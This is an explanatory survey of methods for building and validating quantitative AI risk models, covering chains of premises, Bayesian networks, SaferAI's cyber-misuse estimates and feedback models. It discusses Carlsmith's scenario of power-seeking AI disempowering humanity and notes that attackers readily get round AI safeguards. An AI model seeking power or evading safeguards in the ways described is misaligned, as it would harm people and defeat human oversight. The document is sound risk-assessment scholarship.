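# Validating quantitative AI risk models when there is no ground truth

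## Why AI risk models cannot be checked in the ordinary way

A quantitative AI risk model formally describes how an AI system could contribute to harm, and the modeller uses it to derive a probability, a frequency or an expected loss. The harms are mostly catastrophic, such as large cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Most of the methods come from older fields. Nuclear engineers have broken reactor accidents down into chains of smaller failures since the 1970s, and actuaries similarly quantify the risks of floods and deaths.

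An actuary can roughly check a flood model against historical records. Suppose the model gives a certain water level a 1 percent chance in any year. A hundred river gauges with fifty years of records each provide 5,000 gauge-years of data, so the water should reach that level about fifty times. If it does so 250 times, something is wrong with the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts flood records with the situation in AI. The catastrophes that interest AI risk modellers have not happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well enough to use them instead.

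### What a risk model contains

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps, using whatever evidence is available, such as test results, incident records and expert judgement.

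In a simplified model, criminals make twenty attempts a year on some class of target, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI assistance raises the chance of success to 2 percent, the expected loss doubles, and the modeller reports a baseline of $10 million (the risk without AI assistance) and an uplift of $10 million (the increase that AI causes). A test of how well an AI system writes malicious code is an input to this calculation, but it does not measure damage by itself, because damage also depends on who uses the system, against whom, and how good the defences are. Models used in practice are far larger, and some simulate feedback loops or many interacting actors, but they also produce numbers of this kind.

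Ground truth means the observed outcomes against which someone could score such a number. Without it, modellers need to distinguish verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification is checking that the code or arithmetic does what the modeller says it does, here that twenty times 0.01 times $50 million is $10 million. Validation is checking that the model represents its target well enough for a stated use. Here that means checking whether criminals really make about twenty attempts, whether 1 percent is anywhere near right, and whether those who fail simply try again. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that modellers can verify with high confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck. They were writing about predictions of physical events, which are easier to validate because engineers can often test them in a laboratory.

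Calibration is a property of forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which he or she gives 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time, and finding that out takes a good many forecasts that have come due. (Earth scientists also use "calibration" for the adjustment of a model's parameters until its output matches the data. "Fitting" is a less confusing word for that.)

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as with a fair die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with a die that nobody has examined. In *Validity and Validation of Computer Simulations*, Randall and Ogland-Hand (2023) order situations by how much ignorance they involve. In classical risk, the decision maker knows the probability distribution and lacks only the next draw. Under ambiguity, the distribution itself is unknown. With still more ignorance, the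 decision maker may be unable to list the possible outcomes, and a true surprise is an outcome that was never on the list. Flood insurance is fairly close to classical risk, but AI catastrophe is not. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to missing knowledge: there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and developers produce those systems by optimising billions of numerical parameters instead of designing them part by part. So when a modeller gives a catastrophe a 3 percent chance, the figure mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty.

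### What ten quiet years would show

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence against pessimistic risk estimates, but surprisingly weak evidence.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and suppose for the moment that p never changes and that the years are independent. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^10. To find the highest p that the record leaves standing at 95 percent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 percent and solve:

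p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without an event are therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to about 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take almost 300 years without an event, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

The same record also does little to settle disputes between modellers. Suppose one modeller puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Over fifty years, the first estimate implies roughly a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and the second about 5 percent. But the first modeller gives ten years without a catastrophe a probability of 90 percent and the second gives them 99 percent, so ten such years would favour the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.1.

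Even the 26 percent limit assumes that p stays constant, which is hard to believe for a changing technology. Ten years without a catastrophe constrain only the total risk over the decade. At 95 percent confidence, the expected number of catastrophes in that period was no more than about three. Spread evenly, that is 0.3 a year, which gives the 26 percent limit. If the expected number instead doubled every year, half of the decade's total would fall in the last year, and the record would be compatible with a 78 percent chance of catastrophe in year ten and a 95 percent chance in year eleven. Nobody has measured such a doubling, and the risk could equally have fallen as defenders improved. The limit on next year's risk depends almost entirely on the assumed trend, which cannot be estimated from a record with no catastrophes.

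Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capability as one of the features that distinguish AI from older safety-critical industries, because an improvement in the underlying technology can suddenly change the odds. It is also doubtful that trials are independent. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or access. An attacker who has failed a hundred times has learned something from those attempts, so a modeller who treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

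### Confirmation without proof

Earth scientists have had a version of this argument. In the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would stay safe far into the future, and modellers had taken to describing their work as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establishing that the model is true, which requires much more than checking its code. They accepted that a purely mathematical component may be provable.

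Their reason is that proof needs a closed system, one in which nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. Natural systems are open. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, the measurements rest on further assumptions, and conditions change in ways the equations don't include. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the main hypothesis or with any of the auxiliary assumptions needed to run the model. A successful prediction is, if anything, harder to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out or a quite different model might have given the same output. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

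In the toy model of cybercrime, twenty clumsy attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, produce the same expected loss as two expert attempts, each with a 10 percent chance. An analyst could not tell the two cases apart from records of annual losses. The difference matters because an AI tool that made clumsy attackers competent would greatly increase expected losses in the first case but barely change them in the second.

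On this account, a match with observation provides confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. It never becomes proof, and it may not carry over to the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models some years after the models were used to make predictions. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or had failed to anticipate a change in conditions. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that the main value of models is heuristic, in that they help to direct further study and challenge existing ideas.

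The logic seems right, but it applies to every empirical theory. The actuary's flood model can't be verified in this sense any more than a model of AI catastrophe can. The two differ in how much confirmation each can get.

### Adequate for what?

Rykiel (1996) noticed that some ecologists called model validation essential while others called it impossible. Both camps can be right if they mean different things by "validation". In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) starts from the 1994 article and also worries about overconfidence, but thinks that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim. Scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false, because they deliberately simplified it, but they can test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

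In Parker's main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context of use if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context covers the users, their method and the circumstances of use. A highly accurate model can therefore be inadequate, for instance because it is too complicated for its users to learn anything from, and a crude one can be adequate.

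Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, by using it repeatedly and counting successes. Parker gives an example, close to the AI problem, where this will not do. Nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model of radioactive fallout works. Evaluators can test the model indirectly, on the spread of other materials in other places, but success at flat sites is weak support if the reactor stands among hills. Parker also describes a model that Dutch researchers built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They could not test its long-range predictions directly, so they checked whether it reproduced past water levels on the right side of the thresholds where damage begins, whether changes to the dikes in the model had effects that experts found plausible, and whether it ran fast enough to compare many policies.

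The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for its purpose, such as long-term climate prediction. Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing what could happen instead of what will. Parker accepts that sometimes no one may have good evidence that a model is adequate for any such purpose, and regards this as a limit of current knowledge.

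For AI, asking whether a risk model is adequate for a particular purpose is better than asking whether it is "valid". The toy model might be good enough to show that the success rate of attacks should be measured first, but useless for certifying that annual losses will stay below some legal limit. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when one group generates data and another uses them. The example comes from microbiome research, but AI risk modellers are in a similar position when they use scores from tests that other people designed to compare AI systems.

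The more serious worry is who picks the purpose. Modellers at Yucca Mountain had already proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate.

### What the law now asks for

AI regulation raises the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's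 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to modelling each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The glossary defines that term only in general terms, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. The measure on risk modelling names no method and sets no test that a risk model must pass. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use a label such as "moderate" or "critical" as the estimate. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that may have to reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and no such history exists for catastrophic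 risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier AI models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. They add that both the European and the Californian rules leave the details of method largely undefined, and that specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If a company reports a very low risk under either set of rules, events are unlikely to prove the estimate wrong, because a decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with both that estimate and one a hundred times higher.

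The workshop report describes a dilemma. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid the outcomes that would allow the comparison. Jackson and colleagues answer in part that risk modelling never aimed at perfect prediction, and that decision makers need only enough information to choose reasonably under uncertainty. The participants did not settle how much information is enough, or which standards of validation are both achievable and sufficient. They proposed partial checks, such as running a controlled trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the figure in the risk model.

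## How probabilistic scenario models of AI risk are built

A probabilistic scenario model breaks a path to harm into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities into one figure. The simplest version is a single chain in which every step has to happen for the harm to follow, so the modeller multiplies the probabilities.

### A chain of six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known chain of this kind. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He began in 2021 with six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

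| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy them exist | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
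| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall figure from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Because that figure is a product of six numbers, modest changes to several of them can double it. Raising each of the first five by about 15 percent of its value would be enough, as would raising the third alone from 40 to 80 percent.

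Carlsmith prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive, and a reader who rejects the 5 percent can point to the row that seems wrong. But he also warns that the answer may depend on how many premises the argument has. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. An assessor who never goes above 90 percent will give ten near-certainties a joint probability of at most 35 percent. The number of premises is also a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims and adds a precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use.

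### Distributions in place of single values

Each figure in the table is a single value, though nobody knows any of them to within a few percentage points. Froolow's essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) proposed replacing each value with a probability distribution and multiplying random draws from those distributions.

A hypothetical chain of five steps shows what this changes. Suppose the modeller thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and that the steps are independent. Each step averages 0.5, so the average risk is 0.5^5, or 3.1 percent, the same as if every step had been fixed at 0.5. Yet none of the 32 possible combinations of high and low values gives a risk close to 3.1 percent. In 26 of them the risk is below 1 percent, and in another five it is 6.6 percent. In the last, all five steps are at 0.9 and the risk is 59 percent, and this combination accounts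 for almost three fifths of the average.

The average is the right summary for someone who wants the probability of catastrophe, even though the typical case is much safer. If the steps are independent, switching from single estimates to distributions doesn't change that average, but it does give a reason to find out which case is the real one.

### One hidden cause

The assumption that the steps have nothing to do with one another matters far more. Keep the same five steps, but let one hidden capability of the AI system settle all of them together. If the system has the capability, every step has a probability of 0.9, and if it lacks it, every step has a probability of 0.1. The two cases are equally likely. The risk is then

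0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.295

or 29.5 percent, more than nine times the earlier answer, although each step still averages 0.5.

Multiplication still works here if the modeller estimates each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it succeeds, the AI system probably has the capability, so the second step has a probability of 0.82. The next three come to about 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, and the product of all five is 29.5 percent again. Carlsmith asks for these conditional probabilities, so his chain is formally sound. It is less clear that an assessor can imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened and estimate the fifth from there. An assessor who considers each step in isolation and writes 0.5 five times will get about 3 percent, which is too low by a factor of about nine.

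A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes to harm, lowering the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there are two routes, each with an average success probability of 50 percent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. If the hidden capability governs both, the chance is 59 percent, because when one route fails, the other probably fails too.

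Modellers can represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a graph without loops whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. In the example, the hidden capability would be a node with an arrow to each of the five steps. For each node, modellers specify the probability of each possible value, given every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If they saw the first step succeed, they would raise the probability of the capability from 50 to 90 percent, and their estimates for the remaining steps would also rise.

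### From a hazard to a dollar figure

Engineers have two standard ways of diagramming a scenario. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward wherever something may succeed or fail. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) places fragments of such trees inside a Bayesian network. The paper comes from SaferAI, as does the work of Touzet and colleagues. Murray and colleagues have so far tested their six-step method in depth only on cyberattacks.

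The modellers build scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists yield 560 combinations, which they narrow down by considering what has happened before, what is plausible and where AI is likely to help. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios over new ones, but defend it because the models look only twelve months ahead.

**Decomposition.** Each scenario has four factors:

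expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The toy model of cybercrime had twenty attempts a year. Here the modeller splits that number into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI may draw in new attackers and may also let each attacker work faster. The modeller also splits the probability of success into probabilities for each stage of the attack, all of which must succeed. How finely to divide the model is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier to answer and easier to match with a test of AI capability. But a finer model leaves out attack routes that nobody has listed, which an expert answering a broad question may allow for. Experts who answer narrow questions may also have different attacks in mind, in which case their combined answers don't describe any single attack.

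**Baseline.** The modellers next use historical rates, incident reports and case studies to estimate what every factor would be without AI assistance, and a specialist reviews the result. Much of the cyber data is two or three years old, which suits a baseline because few attackers used AI then. But the data are incomplete, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

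A **key risk indicator** is a measurable quantity that modellers use to estimate a model's parameters. Murray and colleagues considered incident reports, controlled studies of people working with and without AI, and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. They chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because these are cheap to run and comparable across AI systems. They required benchmarks that the best systems were still far from completing, with tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. For cyberattacks, they chose Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which some of the scenarios depend on.

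To estimate uplift, the modellers ask experts how benchmark scores relate to each factor in the scenario. The experts imagine that attackers have an AI system that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and mostly fails beyond it. For each factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark score to the value of each factor. A scenario with ten factors therefore requires about fifty estimates from each expert in each round.

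**Aggregation.** Where every stage has to succeed, the model multiplies, taking each probability as conditional on success in the stage before:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

This is an AND gate. Where any one of several independent routes is enough, the attacker fails only if every route fails, which gives an OR gate:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

An attacker who can try two independent ways in, with success chances of 30 and 20 percent, has a 44 percent chance of getting in. If a later stage succeeds half the time, the whole attack has a 22 percent chance of success. The method also has a gate for attackers who must commit to one route. In this example, their chance of getting in would be between 20 and 30 percent.

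The modellers turn each expert's answers into distributions before they combine anything. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

with a mean of α/(α + β). It never strays outside the range from 0 to 1, and it can lean heavily to either side. For quantities such as the number of attempts they use the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. It has its peak at the most likely value m and satisfies

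mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attempts is 20, the minimum is 10 and the maximum is 90. The mean is then 30, which is 50% higher than the best guess because of the long upper tail. In practice, a computer adjusts a and b until the distribution fits the expert's range and stated confidence.

In each of many runs, a Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, passes the values through the gates and records the expected annual loss. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves some of the dependence between factors, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one stage may expect the same at others.

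Each pass through this loop calculates the average yearly loss under one set of assumptions. The spread of the results therefore reflects only how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year. In the toy model, the expected loss is $10 million a year, but about 82 percent of years would have no losses, and the rest would have losses of at least $50 million.

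The output can therefore support a claim, with 90 percent confidence, that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, but not, by itself, a claim about the probability that actual damage in a given year will exceed some sum. Murray and colleagues give both kinds of claim as examples of what their method is for. Estimating that probability requires another loop inside the existing one to simulate chance events, which they left out for simplicity. They also expect the method to underestimate total risk where losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

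### What the nine cyber models produced

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human specialists estimated the uplift in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. A language model simulating five different experts made the estimates for the other eight, after its answers on the ransomware scenario were compared with the specialists' answers. In that comparison, the specialists predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

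The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best results were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks.

At the October 2025 level, expected annual losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. They were higher still at the hypothetical level. The team found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them, and an attribution analysis did not identify any of the four factors as the main driver. To test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims, the team included two pairs of scenarios in which target size differed within each pair. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the infrastructure pair,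 more attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

In the remaining two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the October 2025 AI systems reduced expected losses. This is hard to believe, because attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them.

Murray and colleagues suggest two causes, which they think acted together. First, the simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one. Second, the simulated experts failed to reproduce the baseline's uncertainty, often giving a narrow, symmetrical range where the baseline range was wide and lopsided.

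A range that is too narrow can make the PERT formula greatly understate the expected loss. The baseline above has a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 90, which gives a mean of 30. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 20 but gives a range from 10 to 30, the mean drops to 20. If the means for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage all drop by a third in this way, the expected loss falls by 70 percent, even though the best guesses haven't changed.

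The team describes its results as illustrations rather than forecasts and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It does think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. The two falls are a reason to be careful there too, since they are relative results and arose partly because of the width of an estimator's ranges.

### What the trees leave out

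A fault tree counts only the routes that somebody has drawn. The usual remedy is a "leak" term, written here as λ, for the chance that the outcome comes about in some way outside the model:

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term, λ, is important but set it to zero for simplicity. In the example with two ways in, a leak of 5 percent would raise the chance of getting in only from 44 to 47 percent. But if the listed routes had a combined probability of 0.1 percent, a leak of 1 percent would raise the total to 1.1 percent, and nearly all of the risk would come from routes that nobody had modelled. Omissions therefore matter most when the estimated risk is very low, which is when a developer is most likely to cite the estimate. Nobody has a good way to estimate λ, because it covers what the modeller has not thought of.

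Models built as chains also leave out some paths to harm. Carlsmith describes estimates based on his six premises as lower bounds, because power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe before 2070 even if some of the premises are false. The nine cyber scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

Such models do not always give a lower bound on the true risk, though. Leaving out routes makes the estimate too low only if the figures for the included routes are about right. The cyber models also make two assumptions that tend to raise their estimates. They assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, as if its safeguards did nothing, and that defenders do not respond with new defences. The team justifies the first assumption by how easily attackers still get round safeguards, and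 the second by its expectation that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. If safeguards become harder to get round, or defenders keep pace in adopting AI, the models could overstate the risk.

### Bands instead of exact values

SaferAI examines a few scenarios in detail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers more hazards but gives rougher answers. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same.

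The assessors then place each scenario in a band for severity and a band for likelihood. The six severity bands start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths or more. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. To choose one, assessors can split a scenario into a short chain:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

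A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Level 6 includes both a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of at least 700 deaths, and a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of at least 500 million deaths. The expected number of deaths at the lower edge of each severity band is similar, at 7 to 70 in the first case and 5 to 50 in the second.

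With probability bands, assessors don't have to pretend to know whether a risk is 2 or 3 percent. But they rely heavily on examples to understand what each band means, and some of those examples are wrong. The published table puts a straight flush in poker in a more likely band than four of a kind. The two should be swapped, because four of a kind turns up about once in 4,000 deals and a straight flush about once in 70,000.

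The framework also has no step like the OR gate for adding scenarios together. The summary for each group of hazards shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster in the "devastating" band, each one is at level 5, and so is the summary. But the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200, which the framework's table would put at level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues do guard against underestimating the risk when assessors disagree, by having the team keep the highest estimate after discussion.

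### A network for setting thresholds

Some developers and regulators care more about whether an AI system has crossed a threshold than about its expected loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. Most are yes-or-no statements about capability that use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and include no probabilities. A few companies have used numbers. The developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later dropped the figure.

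Jackson and colleagues propose to break each threshold into measurable variables and connect them in a Bayesian network. The last node would have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and its probabilities would change as new test results and incident reports came in. At first, most of the inputs would be expert opinion, which the modeller can treat as a small data set. If an expert's estimate of 20 percent is weighted as ten observations, it becomes a Beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 8. If attackers then succeed in five of ten real trials, the distribution updates to α = 7 and β = 13, and the estimate rises to 35 percent.

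The paper presents Monte Carlo simulation as a rival method that typically needs historical data. The SaferAI models suggest that the two methods can be combined and can rely on expert judgement instead, since they run a Monte Carlo simulation through a Bayesian network using experts' estimates. The two approaches differ more in their output. SaferAI's models produce a sum of money, which readers can compare with other losses. A threshold network produces the probability of a label, and someone has to decide beforehand what the label "intolerable" covers. Jackson and colleagues call that a societal question, not a statistical one. They also warn that such a network goes out of date unless someone regularly reviews both its structure and its numbers.

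A better chance of success should also attract more attackers, whose successes would pay for further attempts. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between success and the number of actors, and their network covers a single year. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so to model this cycle, a modeller would have to repeat the graph for each period or use a different kind of model.

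## How feedback and agent-based models of AI risk are built

A chain-of-events model runs one way, from a hazard to a harm, but in practice later steps also affect earlier ones. Companies that suffer attacks improve their defences, a developer that cuts corners pressures its rivals to do the same, and governments regulate after accidents. Modellers who think these responses matter more than the individual probabilities tend to build simulations instead of Bayesian networks.

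Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends simulating a rule before adopting it, mainly to expose unintended consequences, and doesn't expect accurate predictions. Regulated companies adapt, and may split a high-risk system into parts that fall below a legal threshold or pass the risk on to their customers, so that recorded risk falls while the harm moves elsewhere. The argument relies on general properties of complex systems and doesn't estimate how much harm a particular rule would displace.

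### Stocks, flows and a model of pausing AI

A system-dynamics model consists of stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub or the number of unfixed software flaws. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flow, directly or through other quantities. In a reinforcing loop, a larger stock grows faster, as savings do with compound interest. A balancing loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does. The modeller writes an equation for each flow, and a computer uses the equations to update the stocks in small time steps.

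In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a model of this kind to study how governments might come to pause AI development. It has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, holds the technical and market forces that drive development. These feed into Perception, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into Response, where lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation. Regulation then slows growth in the Reality layer.

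This loop contains smaller ones. Better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. They also give safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but the systems that need controlling become more powerful at the same time. Harm to the public creates grievance and then pressure for regulation. Activists speed up this process, and companies with money at stake obstruct it.

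The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, where the team expects many of its assumptions to fail. The common scale lets the model connect quantities that have no common unit, but it is unclear what data could show that public grievance is 0.6 rather than 0.4. The model also turns sudden events into averages. It represents serious accidents, which happen at irregular intervals, as a smooth "incident rate". A government that does nothing for nine years and then legislates within a month of a disaster would look like one that tightens its rules a little every year.

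The builders think most of the insight comes from drawing the diagram, because it forces people to state what affects what. They use the simulated curves mainly as a consistency check and don't offer them as forecasts. If a run gave an implausible result, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This seems a good way to find gaps in one's thinking, and the team found many. But because they adjusted the model until it matched their expectations, the match is not evidence that the model is right.

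The model produces a set of curves that keep accelerating, slow down or flatten. Many steps lie between an advance in capability and a new regulation, and each adds delay and weakens the response. The team's most practical suggestion is therefore that a seemingly weak transparency law could be valuable if it lets governments respond sooner to accidents.

### Whether the limiter keeps up

The team also built a much smaller model in which a capacity feeds on itself and a limiter grows in response to the gap between them. Two equations reproduce its behaviour. With C for the capacity and L for the limiter:

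dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

Here a is the rate at which the gap turns into new capacity, and b is the rate at which it turns into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap G = C − L changes:

dG/dt = (a − b)G

If b is below a, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows linearly. If b is above a, the gap closes and capacity levels off. Starting values affect the curve's height and timing but not which of the three shapes it takes.

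Suppose that capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0 and a is 0.5 per year. Capacity then develops as follows.

| b (per year) | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 113 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 26 |
| 0.55 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 10 |

After three years the cases are hard to tell apart, although one eventually levels off at 11 and another grows without limit. An analyst would have to know both rates to within a few percent to tell which future the model implies, and nobody has measured either rate.

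The three-way result also assumes that the limiter responds at once. A delay can change the shape of the curve as well as its timing. If the limiter responds to the gap as it was four years earlier and b is 0.55, capacity no longer levels off but ends up growing by about 46 percent a year, compared with 65 percent without a limiter. With a at 0.5, no value of b can close the gap for good once the delay exceeds two years, because a strong but late response makes the gap swing more and more widely.

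### A model of the whole economy

The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to simulate how AI automation would affect economic growth. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that economists developed mainly for climate change, and it has three modules.

The AI development module converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The automation module converts effective compute into AI labour. The amounts of effective compute used to train and run AI systems determine what share of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The macroeconomic module combines human labour, AI labour and capital into total output. Some of that output goes back into AI, so the three modules form a reinforcing loop.

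An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximise the discounted value of future consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how the technology will develop. One optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, and another makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research.

Users can change the returns to research, the cost of expanding capital quickly, the physical limits on hardware, the computing power needed for full automation, and how easily AI labour can substitute for human labour. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to tasks that AI can't do or all leave the labour force permanently. This choice can greatly affect output. In an extreme case, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 90 percent of them at almost no cost. Output can then rise tenfold if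 every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, but it doesn't rise at all if they all leave the labour force, because the remaining tasks have no more workers than before.

*GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of training data, and represents all algorithmic progress with one number. Its list of tasks is fixed, so automation creates no new kinds of work, and it omits productivity growth that comes from research outside AI. Epoch AI acknowledges all these gaps.

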